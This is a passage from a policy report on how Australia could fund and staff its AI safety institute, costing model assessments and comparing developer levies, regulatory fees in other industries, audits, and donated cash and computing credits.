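The institute also could not keep someone at work around the clock to respond to incidents. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 38, so one permanently staffed desk takes at least five people once holidays are included. An on-call rota would cost far less and would improve on the inbox that staff checked once a day when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. A national cyber agency that already has night staff could also take the first call and wake someone at the institute.

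Two people can't monitor AI's effects on a whole country either. They could collect reports from regulators and look for patterns, but they would depend on those regulators to notice and record the harm. This task probably has the widest gap of any on the list between what the institute has promised and what it can deliver.

### What the new assessments would cost

The cost of the November plan depends mainly on how many models the institute must assess and how deeply. If the law covers six developers and each releases four significant models a year, the institute would have to do 24 assessments a year. That may be an underestimate, since OpenAI and Anthropic released at least four models between them in September 2026 alone.

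A tester who costs A$250,000 a year and works 44 weeks costs about A$5,700 per working week. An assessment that takes five testers six weeks and uses A$100,000 of computing therefore costs about A$270,000. The table compares this with an assessment half as deep and one twice as deep. It assumes that the institute now sets aside A$2.3 million a year for testing, with A$1.5 million for six testers and A$0.8 million for computing.

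| Weeks of work per model | Computing per model | Cost per model | Models for A$2.3 million | Cost of 24 models | Institute's total budget for 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A$50,000 | A$135,000 | 17 | A$3.2 million | A$9.7 million |
| 30 | A$100,000 | A$270,000 | 8 | A$6.5 million | A$13 million |
| 60 | A$200,000 | A$541,000 | 4 | A$13 million | A$19.5 million |

On these assumptions, the present budget would pay for eight assessments of medium depth, a third of the 24 the law would require. To do them all, the institute would need about A$13 million a year, roughly 50% more than it has now. If the regulator needed evidence strong enough for court, the institute might have to do the deepest kind of assessment, and its budget would then have to more than double.

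The staff times and computing costs are invented, and the institute could replace them with real ones after its first few assessments. But the real figures would have to be much higher to justify the A$100 million a year that Kate Chaney proposed in Pearls and Irritations. Even at A$541,000 per model, an extra A$91 million would pay for 168 more assessments a year. A budget that large would make sense only with a different mandate, such as leading the field in research or building a domestic testing industry.

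Yearly averages also hide timing. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released three models on a single day. At 30 person-weeks per assessment, six testers would need five weeks for each model and would finish the third 15 weeks after the release. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and Australians would have used it for more than three months without an independent check. Finishing every report within six weeks would require about 15 testers in such a month, even if six could handle the yearly total.

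### Whether the institute can hire them

A budget is useful only if the institute can hire people with it. When Ayres announced the Australian institute, he expected it to be running early in 2026. In May, the department would say only that the institute would be "operational soon" (ABC News, 2026). Its first vacancies were open only to Australian citizens, which excludes many foreign specialists who might otherwise move there.

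Good Ancestors, a charity that has campaigned for an Australian institute since 2023, asked 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy what would attract them to it or put them off. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) published the main results:

- 67.9 per cent said that strong international connections would help attract them or people like them.
- 90 per cent said that an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker.
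- More than half said that they would not join if the institute had less than A$10 million a year.
- 58.2 per cent wanted it to work on both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6 per cent on catastrophic risks only, and 11.2 per cent on broader harms only.

The institute's budget is below A$10 million in every year, so taken literally, the survey means that more than half of these specialists would refuse to work there. That is probably too pessimistic. People who want a bigger institute have a reason to say that a small one would put them off, and saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to anything. Their responses to actual job offers would be a better test. The respondents were also already interested in AI safety, some might apply for the posts or for grants, and the charity running the poll wanted a strong institute. The survey is a useful guide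 to what such people care about, but it can't show how much money an institute needs.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. No whole number of people out of 139 comes to 58.2 per cent, so at least a few must have skipped that question.

The finding on bureaucracy deserves more weight than the one on money, because it is cheaper to act on and the respondents had less to gain from it. Britain's experience also supports it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited the British institute with bringing leading technical specialists into government despite paying less than private companies. A larger budget may have helped by giving those specialists more computing power and colleagues. But Australia could let researchers publish, hire quickly and travel to partner institutes without spending much more.

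If recruitment is slow, the institute may not be able to spend even its present budget for a year or two. Extra money in 2027 would then not help much unless the government let the institute carry the unspent part forward.

### More money, fewer tasks or tests from contractors

The costing suggests that Australia's budget is probably adequate for the advisory institute ministers announced in 2025, provided the institute isn't expected to examine every model. The budget is almost certainly too small for the duty ministers proposed in November 2026. They can add money, remove tasks or buy tests from other organisations.

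An extra A$4.2 million a year would raise the budget to A$13 million and pay for 24 medium-depth assessments. Over four years this would cost A$17 million, about 0.1 per cent of the A$14 billion in revenue that the treasurer expects to lose. The strongest reason to spend the money is that a law requiring checks that nobody has time to do would be worse than no law. Either companies would have to wait for approval or, if the law let them release models in the meantime, the checks would come too late to matter.

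More money can't secure access to companies' models, however. Even the British institute has no legal power to make companies share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Australia's plan would create such a power by letting the regulator penalise a company that refused a check. The penalty's effect would depend on how much the company values the Australian market, since it might pay the fine or delay its model's release there instead of complying. The government should therefore be fairly sure of the legal powers before it hires a large team of testers to use them.

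Narrowing the mandate would cost less. The institute could stop its own research and leave the monitoring of everyday harms to regulators, which would free five people to join its six testers. Together they could do about 16 medium assessments a year if the institute also moved some of its grant money into computing. But its tests would become outdated sooner, and ministers would lose their best chance of noticing harms that fall between two regulators. The Good Ancestors survey suggests that a narrower mandate would also attract fewer specialists, since a majority wanted the institute to cover both kinds of risk.

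A better way to narrow the work is for the law to require a full assessment only when a model is much more capable than its predecessor or has a new ability, such as acting on websites without supervision. For other models, the institute could check the developer's own results, read British or American findings where it can get them, and run a short set of tests in a week or two. If 8 of the 24 models needed a full assessment and the other 16 each needed three weeks of work and A$10,000 of computing, the total cost would be about A$2.6 million, only A$0.3 million more than the assumed testing budget.

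A model can gain a dangerous skill without looking much more capable overall, so the short tests have to be good enough to catch it. The institute would also need the right to order a full assessment when something looks wrong.

Ministers could also buy tests from contractors. Suppose a contractor charges A$400,000 per assessment and the institute needs two people to write the contracts and judge the results, at a combined A$0.5 million a year. Employing six testers instead costs A$1.5 million a year, plus A$100,000 of computing for each assessment.

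| Assessments a year | Bought from contractors | Done by the institute's six testers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A$1.3 million | A$1.7 million |
| 4 | A$2.1 million | A$1.9 million |
| 8 | A$3.7 million | A$2.3 million |

Contractors are cheaper than the institute's own staff only for up to three assessments a year. Above that, contractors could still help in a busy month. If three models arrived together, the institute could assess one itself and pay contractors A$800,000 to assess the other two, rather than spend A$2.25 million a year on nine extra testers.

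Australia has some outside expertise to draw on. The Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* records three testing exercises with the international network of safety institutes. But these joint exercises aimed to improve test methods, which is different from assessing a model when the result could lead to a fine, and a small organisation may not have enough people for several assessments at once. A foreign contractor might have more staff but would also be more likely to work for the companies it was assessing. The government could require contractors to disclose such work and bar them from testing their own clients' models, but it would then have fewer contractors to choose from and would probably pay more.

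Australia's most sensible course is probably to set a threshold for full assessments, employ enough staff for an ordinary year and keep a reserve for contractors. With the threshold described above, this would cost about A$10.4 million a year: the present A$8.8 million, A$0.3 million for extra testing, and A$1.3 million for two contracted assessments and the staff to supervise them. If ministers want a full assessment of every new model, they should expect to pay A$13 million or more, and to raise that sum if developers release models more often. Developers' decisions would drive that cost, so ministers might reasonably ask them to pay it.

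## Compulsory fees and levies on AI companies

A government can make AI companies pay for oversight in five main ways:

- A levy starts from what the overseer costs and divides that sum among a class of firms, whether or not the overseer examines each of them that year.
- An assessment fee is the price of one piece of work, such as testing one model.
- An earmarked tax starts from a rate, such as 1 per cent of revenue, and reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose.
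- A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule.
- An audit duty makes the developer hire and pay a private auditor, so the money never reaches the government.

Of these, a levy is the best suited to funding a permanent institute.

### What each device can pay for

Norland's institute needs 9 million crowns to test six models a year: 6 million for fixed costs and half a million per model. An assessment fee of half a million per model would bring in 3 million and leave the fixed costs unpaid. The institute could charge 1.5 million instead, but if developers released only four models in a year, it would collect 6 million against costs of 8 million. It would also have a financial reason to test models that didn't need testing.

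An earmarked 1 per cent tax on AI revenue of 900 million crowns would raise the same 9 million. The tax would raise twice what the institute needed if revenue doubled, but would not cover its fixed costs if revenue halved. A reserve fund could even out these swings, but a new institute has none.

Fines are an even worse source of funding, because a country whose companies obey the law collects nothing. An overseer that keeps the fines also has a reason to look for violations. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoided this by sending fines to a fund under the state's attorney general, not to the agency that oversees developers.

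A levy avoids these problems because the government sets the total before it sets each company's share. How it divides the total still matters a great deal. Suppose three developers sell AI in Norland and have to cover the institute's budget of 9 million crowns.

| Developer | Local revenue | Models tested | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 million | 1 | 3 million (0.5% of revenue) | 6 million (1%) | 1.5 million (0.25%) |
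| B | 250 million | 2 | 3 million (1.2%) | 2.5 million (1%) | 3 million (1.2%) |
| C | 50 million | 3 | 3 million (6%) | 0.5 million (1%) | 4.5 million (9%) |

Charging developers equal shares, or shares based on tests, could drive the smallest one out of the country. Shares based on revenue would be easier for it to bear, but the institute would then get two-thirds of its money from developer A.

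### How regulators in other industries charge

Charges of this kind are common where products are dangerous and a few firms make them.

| Regulator's work | Who pays | Formula | Share of cost covered | Who sets the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug review | Makers of prescription drugs | A fee per application and a yearly fee per approved product | About two-thirds of the human drugs programme | Congress, every five years, after talks between the agency and industry |
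| Australian medicines regulation | Suppliers of medicines and medical devices | Application fees and yearly charges per registered product | About 96% | The government, through regulations |
| US nuclear regulation | Licence holders and applicants | Hourly fees for specific work and yearly fees | Nearly all, apart from items Congress excludes | Congress, every year |
| EU supervision of large platforms | Very large online platforms and search engines | Estimated costs divided according to user numbers | All of the estimated costs, subject to a cap for each company | The European Commission |

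The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act since 1992. An application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. Since 2018, application fees have been set to supply only a fifth of the fee income, and yearly fees on approved products supply the rest. Like Norland's institute, the FDA has to pay its staff the same amount in a year with few applications. The act lets the agency spend the fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set level, which discourages Congress from replacing public money with fees.

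Australia's medicines regulator relies on industry even more, for 96 per cent of its budget according to Demasi's 2022 BMJ article, *From FDA to MHRA: are drug regulators for hire?* Australian ministers would therefore have a precedent for charging AI developers, although medicines suppliers pay for permission to sell a product, and an AI safety institute does not grant such permission.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding arrangement may suit an institute best. Congress decides each year what the commission may spend, and the commission then sets its fees to recover nearly all of it. Cutting its budget saves the Treasury very little, because the fees fall by almost the same amount. A finance minister looking for savings would have little reason to cut an institute funded this way, though the companies paying the fees would have a reason to ask for cuts.

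### The EU's platform fee and the 2025 rulings

The closest precedent is the fee the EU charges large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, because several of the companies that pay it also develop frontier models. The fee funds the European Commission's supervision of services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025, according to Euronews (2025). That is roughly £50 million, or about three-quarters of the British AI Security Institute's yearly budget.

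The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year, including investigations, monitoring and databases. It divides them among the designated services based on how many days each was on the list and how many users it has. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023). The fees are "external assigned revenue", money reserved in the EU budget for this work. The Commission must report to the European Parliament and the member states each year on its costs and the fees it charged.

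Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. The Commission had calculated user numbers using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because companies counted their users in different ways and some withheld information. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers companies reported.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted a common method for counting users. It reasoned that the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, not on its exact number of users. If a data firm overestimates every platform's users by 10 per cent, each platform's share of the fee stays the same. If platforms use their own methods instead, the one that counts most strictly pays too little.

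The court still annulled the decisions, because the Commission had put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The Commission should have adopted the method in a delegated act, a type of EU law on which it must consult national experts and to which the Parliament and the member states can object. The judges found no error in the companies' duty to pay, according to the press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

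The Commission therefore kept its income, but the ruling came almost two years after the bills. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat have since filed further actions against the fees, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). They object to the user figures and to the use of profits from a whole corporate group. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024. A company with Meta's income can afford to litigate over such a sum for years, while a small country's institute would have trouble paying lawyers to defend its levy. Parliament could reduce the risk of such lawsuits by writing the method for dividing the levy into the law itself.

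Capping the fee at a share of profit would also work badly for AI. A developer that spends all its income on computing may report no profit, so a cap of 0.05 per cent of profit would reduce its fee to zero. The institute would then have to charge profitable companies more or accept a smaller budget. Local revenue is a better basis because a company can't reduce it by investing heavily.

### New York and Illinois charge frontier developers

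Two American states have passed levies for AI oversight. From January 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers for an office in its Department of Financial Services that will receive their safety reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It requires them to pay "pro rata shares" of the office's direct and indirect costs. The department already bills banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms for their own supervision.

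Illinois will begin charging in the same month. Its emergency management agency will estimate the yearly cost of administering the law and divide it among the large developers. If the estimate is too low, the agency can add the deficit to a later charge. This gives the agency less reason to keep costs down, so a legislature copying the idea should probably cap the charges.

Neither law defines how to calculate a pro rata share. Shares could be equal or based on revenue, and Norland's example suggests that the difference could be large for a small developer. New York's department can settle the question by regulation because the amended act gives it broad rulemaking powers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The European rulings are a reason to settle it openly before sending the first bills.

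These levies pay for administering reporting laws, not for a laboratory that tests models. To fund its institute through a levy, a country would have to give the institute legal duties, such as checking models for a regulator, and state that the cost of those duties is recoverable. Australia's planned regulator would create such duties.

Most proposals to tax AI would fund things other than safety institutes. In September 2026, Democrats in the US House proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process. The money would fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would pay for apprenticeships, support for displaced workers, and energy and water systems (Reason Foundation, *Democrats pivot on AI*). The head of the French developer Mistral has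 suggested supporting culture with a levy on the revenue of every commercial AI provider in Europe, including foreign ones (ITPro, *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*).

An institute that relied on this kind of tax would have to compete with displaced workers and artists for the revenue. A levy limited to the institute's own costs is better for it because such a levy raises too little money to attract many rivals.

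### Whether developers should pay

The argument for a levy depends on the premises that those who create a risk should pay for overseeing it, that the government can collect the money, and that the payments will not bias the overseer.

The premise about responsibility is strong for testing frontier models. The test is needed only because a developer decides to release a model, and the developer earns money from it. If taxpayers pay for the test, they subsidise the product. The premise is weaker for an institute's other work. When Australia's institute advises a hospital on buying software or explains foreign research to ministers, the public gets most of the benefit, and the hospital's own choices may create much of the risk.

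A version of Australia's institute that fully assesses only the models that need it would cost about A$10.4 million a year, on the estimates in the previous section. About A$3.9 million of that is for testing and for hiring and supervising contractors. It seems fair for developers to pay the A$3.9 million and taxpayers the other A$6.5 million. The taxpayers' share would also keep the institute open if a court suspended the levy.

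Developers have a fairly weak case against levies if they argue that they already pay taxes and test their own models. A company that sells in a country through a foreign subsidiary may pay little tax there, and independent checks exist because the public can't rely on a company's own tests. A stronger objection is that fixed charges help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals. New York and Illinois largely avoid this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

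To collect a tax on AI, a government has to define what the tax covers, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that governments have struggled to do so. If Microsoft sells an AI assistant together with a word processor, for example, someone has to decide how much of the price is AI revenue. A levy on a few named developers is easier to collect than a tax on all AI users, because the government can ask each company for its accounts and compare them.

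### Whether fees bend an overseer's judgement

In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA committed to deciding on most applications within a fixed time. The best-known evidence on these fees comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning.

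Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for the first figure. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the drugs approved near deadlines may have been harder to judge regardless of the deadline. A later study by Carpenter and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

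The studies suggest that FDA reviewers made worse decisions under time pressure, but do not show that they favoured companies because of the money. If the deadlines did cause the problems, a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines could have them too. However, the companies obtained the deadlines by negotiating over the fees. AI developers would probably ask for something similar in exchange for a levy, such as a promise to finish every test in two weeks, because a delayed release is expensive for them.

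Credit ratings offer more direct evidence that it matters who pays. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the change before Standard & Poor's, which followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

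Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. The increase appeared only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. A change in bond quality is unlikely to explain the increase, because both agencies rated the same bonds.

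An issuer that dislikes its rating can take its business to another agency, whereas a developer can't choose a different national institute. The study therefore gives serious reason to worry about auditors whom companies hire, but less reason to worry about a levy. A levy is still risky if one company pays most of it. In Norland, developer A pays 6 million of the institute's 9 million crowns when shares depend on revenue. If A threatened to leave the country, the institute's payroll would be at risk, and the director would know that when reporting on A's model.

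Parliament can remove most of this pressure by setting the levy in law and having the treasury collect it. The institute would receive its full budget even if a company paid late, and the treasury would pursue the debt. However, the institute would again depend on parliament for its money. A four-year budget, with the levy treated as separate treasury income, would limit that problem. Industry should not negotiate the total or the time allowed for tests, though it can reasonably ask to see the accounts.

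Independence would be harder to maintain if the government owned part of a developer. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A damaging test result would reduce the value of the government's shares, whereas the revenue from a fixed levy doesn't depend on the developer's share price.

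### Auditors whom developers hire

An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the industry also lobbied against the Illinois law, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

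The Illinois General Assembly included several protections. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have technical expertise and access to the unredacted safety documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest distorts audits and that governments can fix it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers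 assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI company's safety practices. But the experiment assigned plants to groups at random, which makes it much better evidence than a comparison of two industries. A country that copied the Illinois audit could have the government choose the auditor and send the developer the bill.

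Even an honest audit would not replace an institute. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, but does not check whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen. An audit costs the treasury almost nothing, but it does not give the government its own testers. A small country might benefit most by reading the summaries that developers must publish in Illinois, which it can do without passing a law.

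### A levy in a small market

A country with a smaller AI market has to charge a higher levy rate to fund the same institute. Raising A$25 million would take a levy of 2.5 per cent if local AI revenue were A$1 billion, but only 0.25 per cent if it were A$10 billion. The table applies the same calculation to other sums Australia might want to recover.

| Yearly sum | What it would pay for | Rate on A$1 billion | Rate on A$10 billion |
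|---|---|---|---|
| A$3.9 million | Testing and contractors only | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| A$10.4 million | The whole institute, with a threshold for full assessments | 1.04% | 0.10% |
| A$25 million | A much larger institute | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| A$100 million | The institute Kate Chaney proposed | 10% | 1% |

A charge of 0.39 per cent would add about 12 cents to a A$30 monthly subscription if the developer passed it all on. A 10 per cent charge would add A$3, enough to make some customers cancel. The government would also pay part of its own levy through higher prices, because its departments buy AI services. In a market of A$1 billion, a levy could therefore support a modest institute but probably not the one Chaney wants.

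Levies are harder to rely on in smaller economies, where there is less AI revenue to charge. If Kenya's local AI revenue were A$100 million, funding even a A$4 million institute would require a levy of 4 per cent.

A fee based on worldwide profit would not be limited by the size of a small country's market. At the EU's maximum rate of 0.05 per cent, a developer with a profit of A$10 billion would pay A$5 million, however little it sold in Australia. But if 50 countries did the same, together they would take 2.5 per cent of its profit, and each would be charging mostly for sales made elsewhere. A small country is poorly placed to defend such a fee against objections from the company or its government.

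### When every developer is abroad

A country can charge a developer that has no office there by applying the levy to sales instead of headquarters. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, and it bars large developers from any of these activities unless they file a statement and pay their share. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of US$1,000 a day, or US$365,000 a year. This is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, so the ban on operating without payment matters more than the penalty.

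A small country could set the same condition, but the threat is weaker if a developer can afford to leave. Most companies would probably pay 1 per cent of their local revenue to keep the other 99. They might hesitate if the levy came with intrusive tests, or if they expected dozens of countries to copy it. Collecting the levy through cloud providers, app stores and resellers with local offices would make it harder to evade, but these firms would then bear the cost of tracking sales.

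A revenue levy is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model may have no local revenue and so owe nothing, but the institute may still need to test the model. The other developers would then pay for the test unless taxpayers did.

Foreign governments may object too. In June 2025, Canada said it would scrap its digital services tax, a 3 per cent charge on the Canadian revenue of large technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy that recovers a few million dollars for testing is much smaller and closer to an ordinary licence fee. But if most of the companies paying it were American, the US government might still treat it as a tax on American business. The government charging the levy could reduce this risk by applying the same formula to Chinese, European and domestic developers and publishing the costs it recovers.

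A levy also takes time to raise money. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 and set its first fees 13 months later. New York's governor signed the original law in December 2025, and its charges begin in January 2027. A country that planned to fund its institute through a levy would need the treasury to pay for at least the first year, and longer if the companies challenged the levy in court.

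## Voluntary money and computing credits from companies and foundations

A levy takes at least a year to raise money, whereas a company or foundation can give some immediately. But the donor decides how much to give and for how long, so an institute that comes to rely on voluntary contributions has to keep the donor willing to give.

The form of the gift determines what the institute would lose if it stopped.

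| Gift | What it can pay for | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for running costs | Anything, including salaries | Staff lose their jobs |
| Cash for a research fund that the institute manages | Outside researchers' projects | The institute makes fewer grants but keeps its own testers |
| Computing credits | Time on a cloud company's machines | The institute pays, or moves its work to another supplier |
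| Model access | Tests of that company's models | The tests stop, because nobody else can supply an unreleased model |
| Seconded staff | Skills the institute can't hire | The specialists return to their employer with what they have learned |

Cash for running costs is the most useful gift, but it also puts the most jobs at risk if it stops. Access to a company's models may cost the company very little, but it is the hardest gift to replace. Companies also give model credits, which are prepaid use of their own models and so provide both computing and access.

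### The Alignment Project

The best-documented pool of voluntary money is the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute runs. It pays for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control.

The AI Security Institute launched its fund for AI alignment research in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

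| Backers | Sum given in the 2026 announcements |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | None given separately |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | None given separately |
| CIFAR and Canada's AI safety institute | About C$1 million from CIFAR |
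| Australia's AI Safety Institute | None given separately |
| Britain's institute and two British research funders | None given separately |

OpenAI supplied 21 per cent of the fund and almost half of the amount added in February. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes its contribution as a grant of $7.5 million, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. The February announcements don't specify how much Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon gave, or how much of their support was in computing credits.

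The Canadian and Australian institutes are givers here, not receivers. The fund lets them support research without building a grants office of their own.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of £450,000. The non-profit laboratory LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. This research may make future models safer, but governments can't use it in the short term to find out whether a new model can help hackers.

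In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer. The Alignment Project later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million was therefore closer to a one-off sum than yearly income.

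### How the fund chooses projects

Applicants first sent in a short proposal, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned expert. A panel that did not include those experts assessed the final versions.

The Alignment Project's *How to apply* also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria and issue its own grant agreement. A funder may therefore be able to favour the projects it likes, so the money is less pooled than the single total suggests. CIFAR's contribution, for example, went to four Canadian projects.

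OpenAI denies that its money influenced the selection. The timing of the first round supports this. Applications closed in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant five months later, for projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing doesn't show what a large donor might ask for in a later round.

The fund's advisers could have conflicts of interest too. They include Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Neither is known to have influenced an award, but the application guidance does not mention advisers stepping aside when their organisations apply.

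The AI Security Institute has been less involved in selecting recipients for other grants. It explained that two national research funders ran the selection for 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed.

### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab much larger gifts, in a different form. The lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

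The two companies could thus supply two-thirds of the lab's £300 million, none of it in cash. That is a far larger share than OpenAI has in the Alignment Project. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government named no director, site, start date or period for its own £100 million.

If the cash and the companies' help have to last five years, the lab would have £20 million a year in cash and up to £40 million a year in credits and other help. Half the cash would pay for 67 staff at £150,000 each, and each would have to use about £600,000 of the companies' help a year to exhaust the offer. Automated AI agents running day and night could use that much, but people would still have to design the experiments and check the results, and model credits can't buy laboratory benches or secure rooms.

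The companies may also be unable to keep their promise of access, because the White House could ask them to withhold new models from the lab, as it did with the AI Security Institute in September.

Ten days before the lab's announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. General computing ties researchers to the donor less than model credits do, because they can use it to run any published model, while Anthropic's credits run only Anthropic's models. Most of the computing will go to the wider research community through Nvidia's British cloud partners, so it may add little to the institute's own resources.

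### What credits cost the giver and save the receiver

Companies have reason to value the credits they donate at list price, which is what they charge paying customers. That price helps cover research, marketing and profit as well as the computing each request uses. A free request costs the company only the computing, which is a small expense if the machines would otherwise be idle, and unused credits cost it nothing. But if the company is short of computing, each free request displaces one that a customer would have paid for, so the gift costs it nearly the full price.

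Suppose a developer offers Norland's institute 12 million crowns in model credits, which expire after two years. The institute's total budget is 9 million a year, and it tests six models, two of them from this developer. Testing those two uses 0.4 million crowns' worth of credits a year. Its researchers add new experiments that use another 2 million a year, and they leave the rest of the credits unspent. Running the models for the institute costs the developer 40 per cent of the list price.

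| Measure of the gift | Crowns per year |
|---|---|
| List price of the whole offer | 6 million |
| List price of the credits used | 2.4 million |
| Cost to the developer | 0.96 million |
| Cash the institute saves | 0.4 million |

The developer can announce a gift of 12 million crowns that costs it less than 2 million and saves the institute 0.8 million over the two years. The new experiments also have some value, but probably less than their list price, since the institute had not thought them worth buying.

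An institute can't pay its staff with computing credits. Credits support jobs only by freeing cash that the institute was already spending on the same models, and 0.4 million crowns pays for two specialists. Any small institute can free only a little cash this way. On the estimates used earlier, Australia's institute spends about A$0.8 million a year on computing for its tests. Credits that replaced all of that spending would free enough for only three more staff.

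The same sum can also matter far more to the receiver than to the giver. Anthropic's offer to the Biosecurity Lab is worth at most about $134 million. That is about 1 per cent of the company's operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

### Whether sponsors get kinder results

An institute that needs a company's gifts may choose easier tests, soften its wording or hold back a damaging report. The company doesn't have to make threats, because the institute's director knows who supplies the credits and when they expire. Careers can create similar ties. Matt Clifford, who praised the Biosecurity Lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The British institute's staff include former senior employees of OpenAI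 and Google DeepMind.

Medical research offers the most evidence on sponsorship, because companies often pay for trials of their own products. The Cochrane Collaboration, which systematically reviews medical evidence, examined 48 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were more likely to find that a drug or device worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

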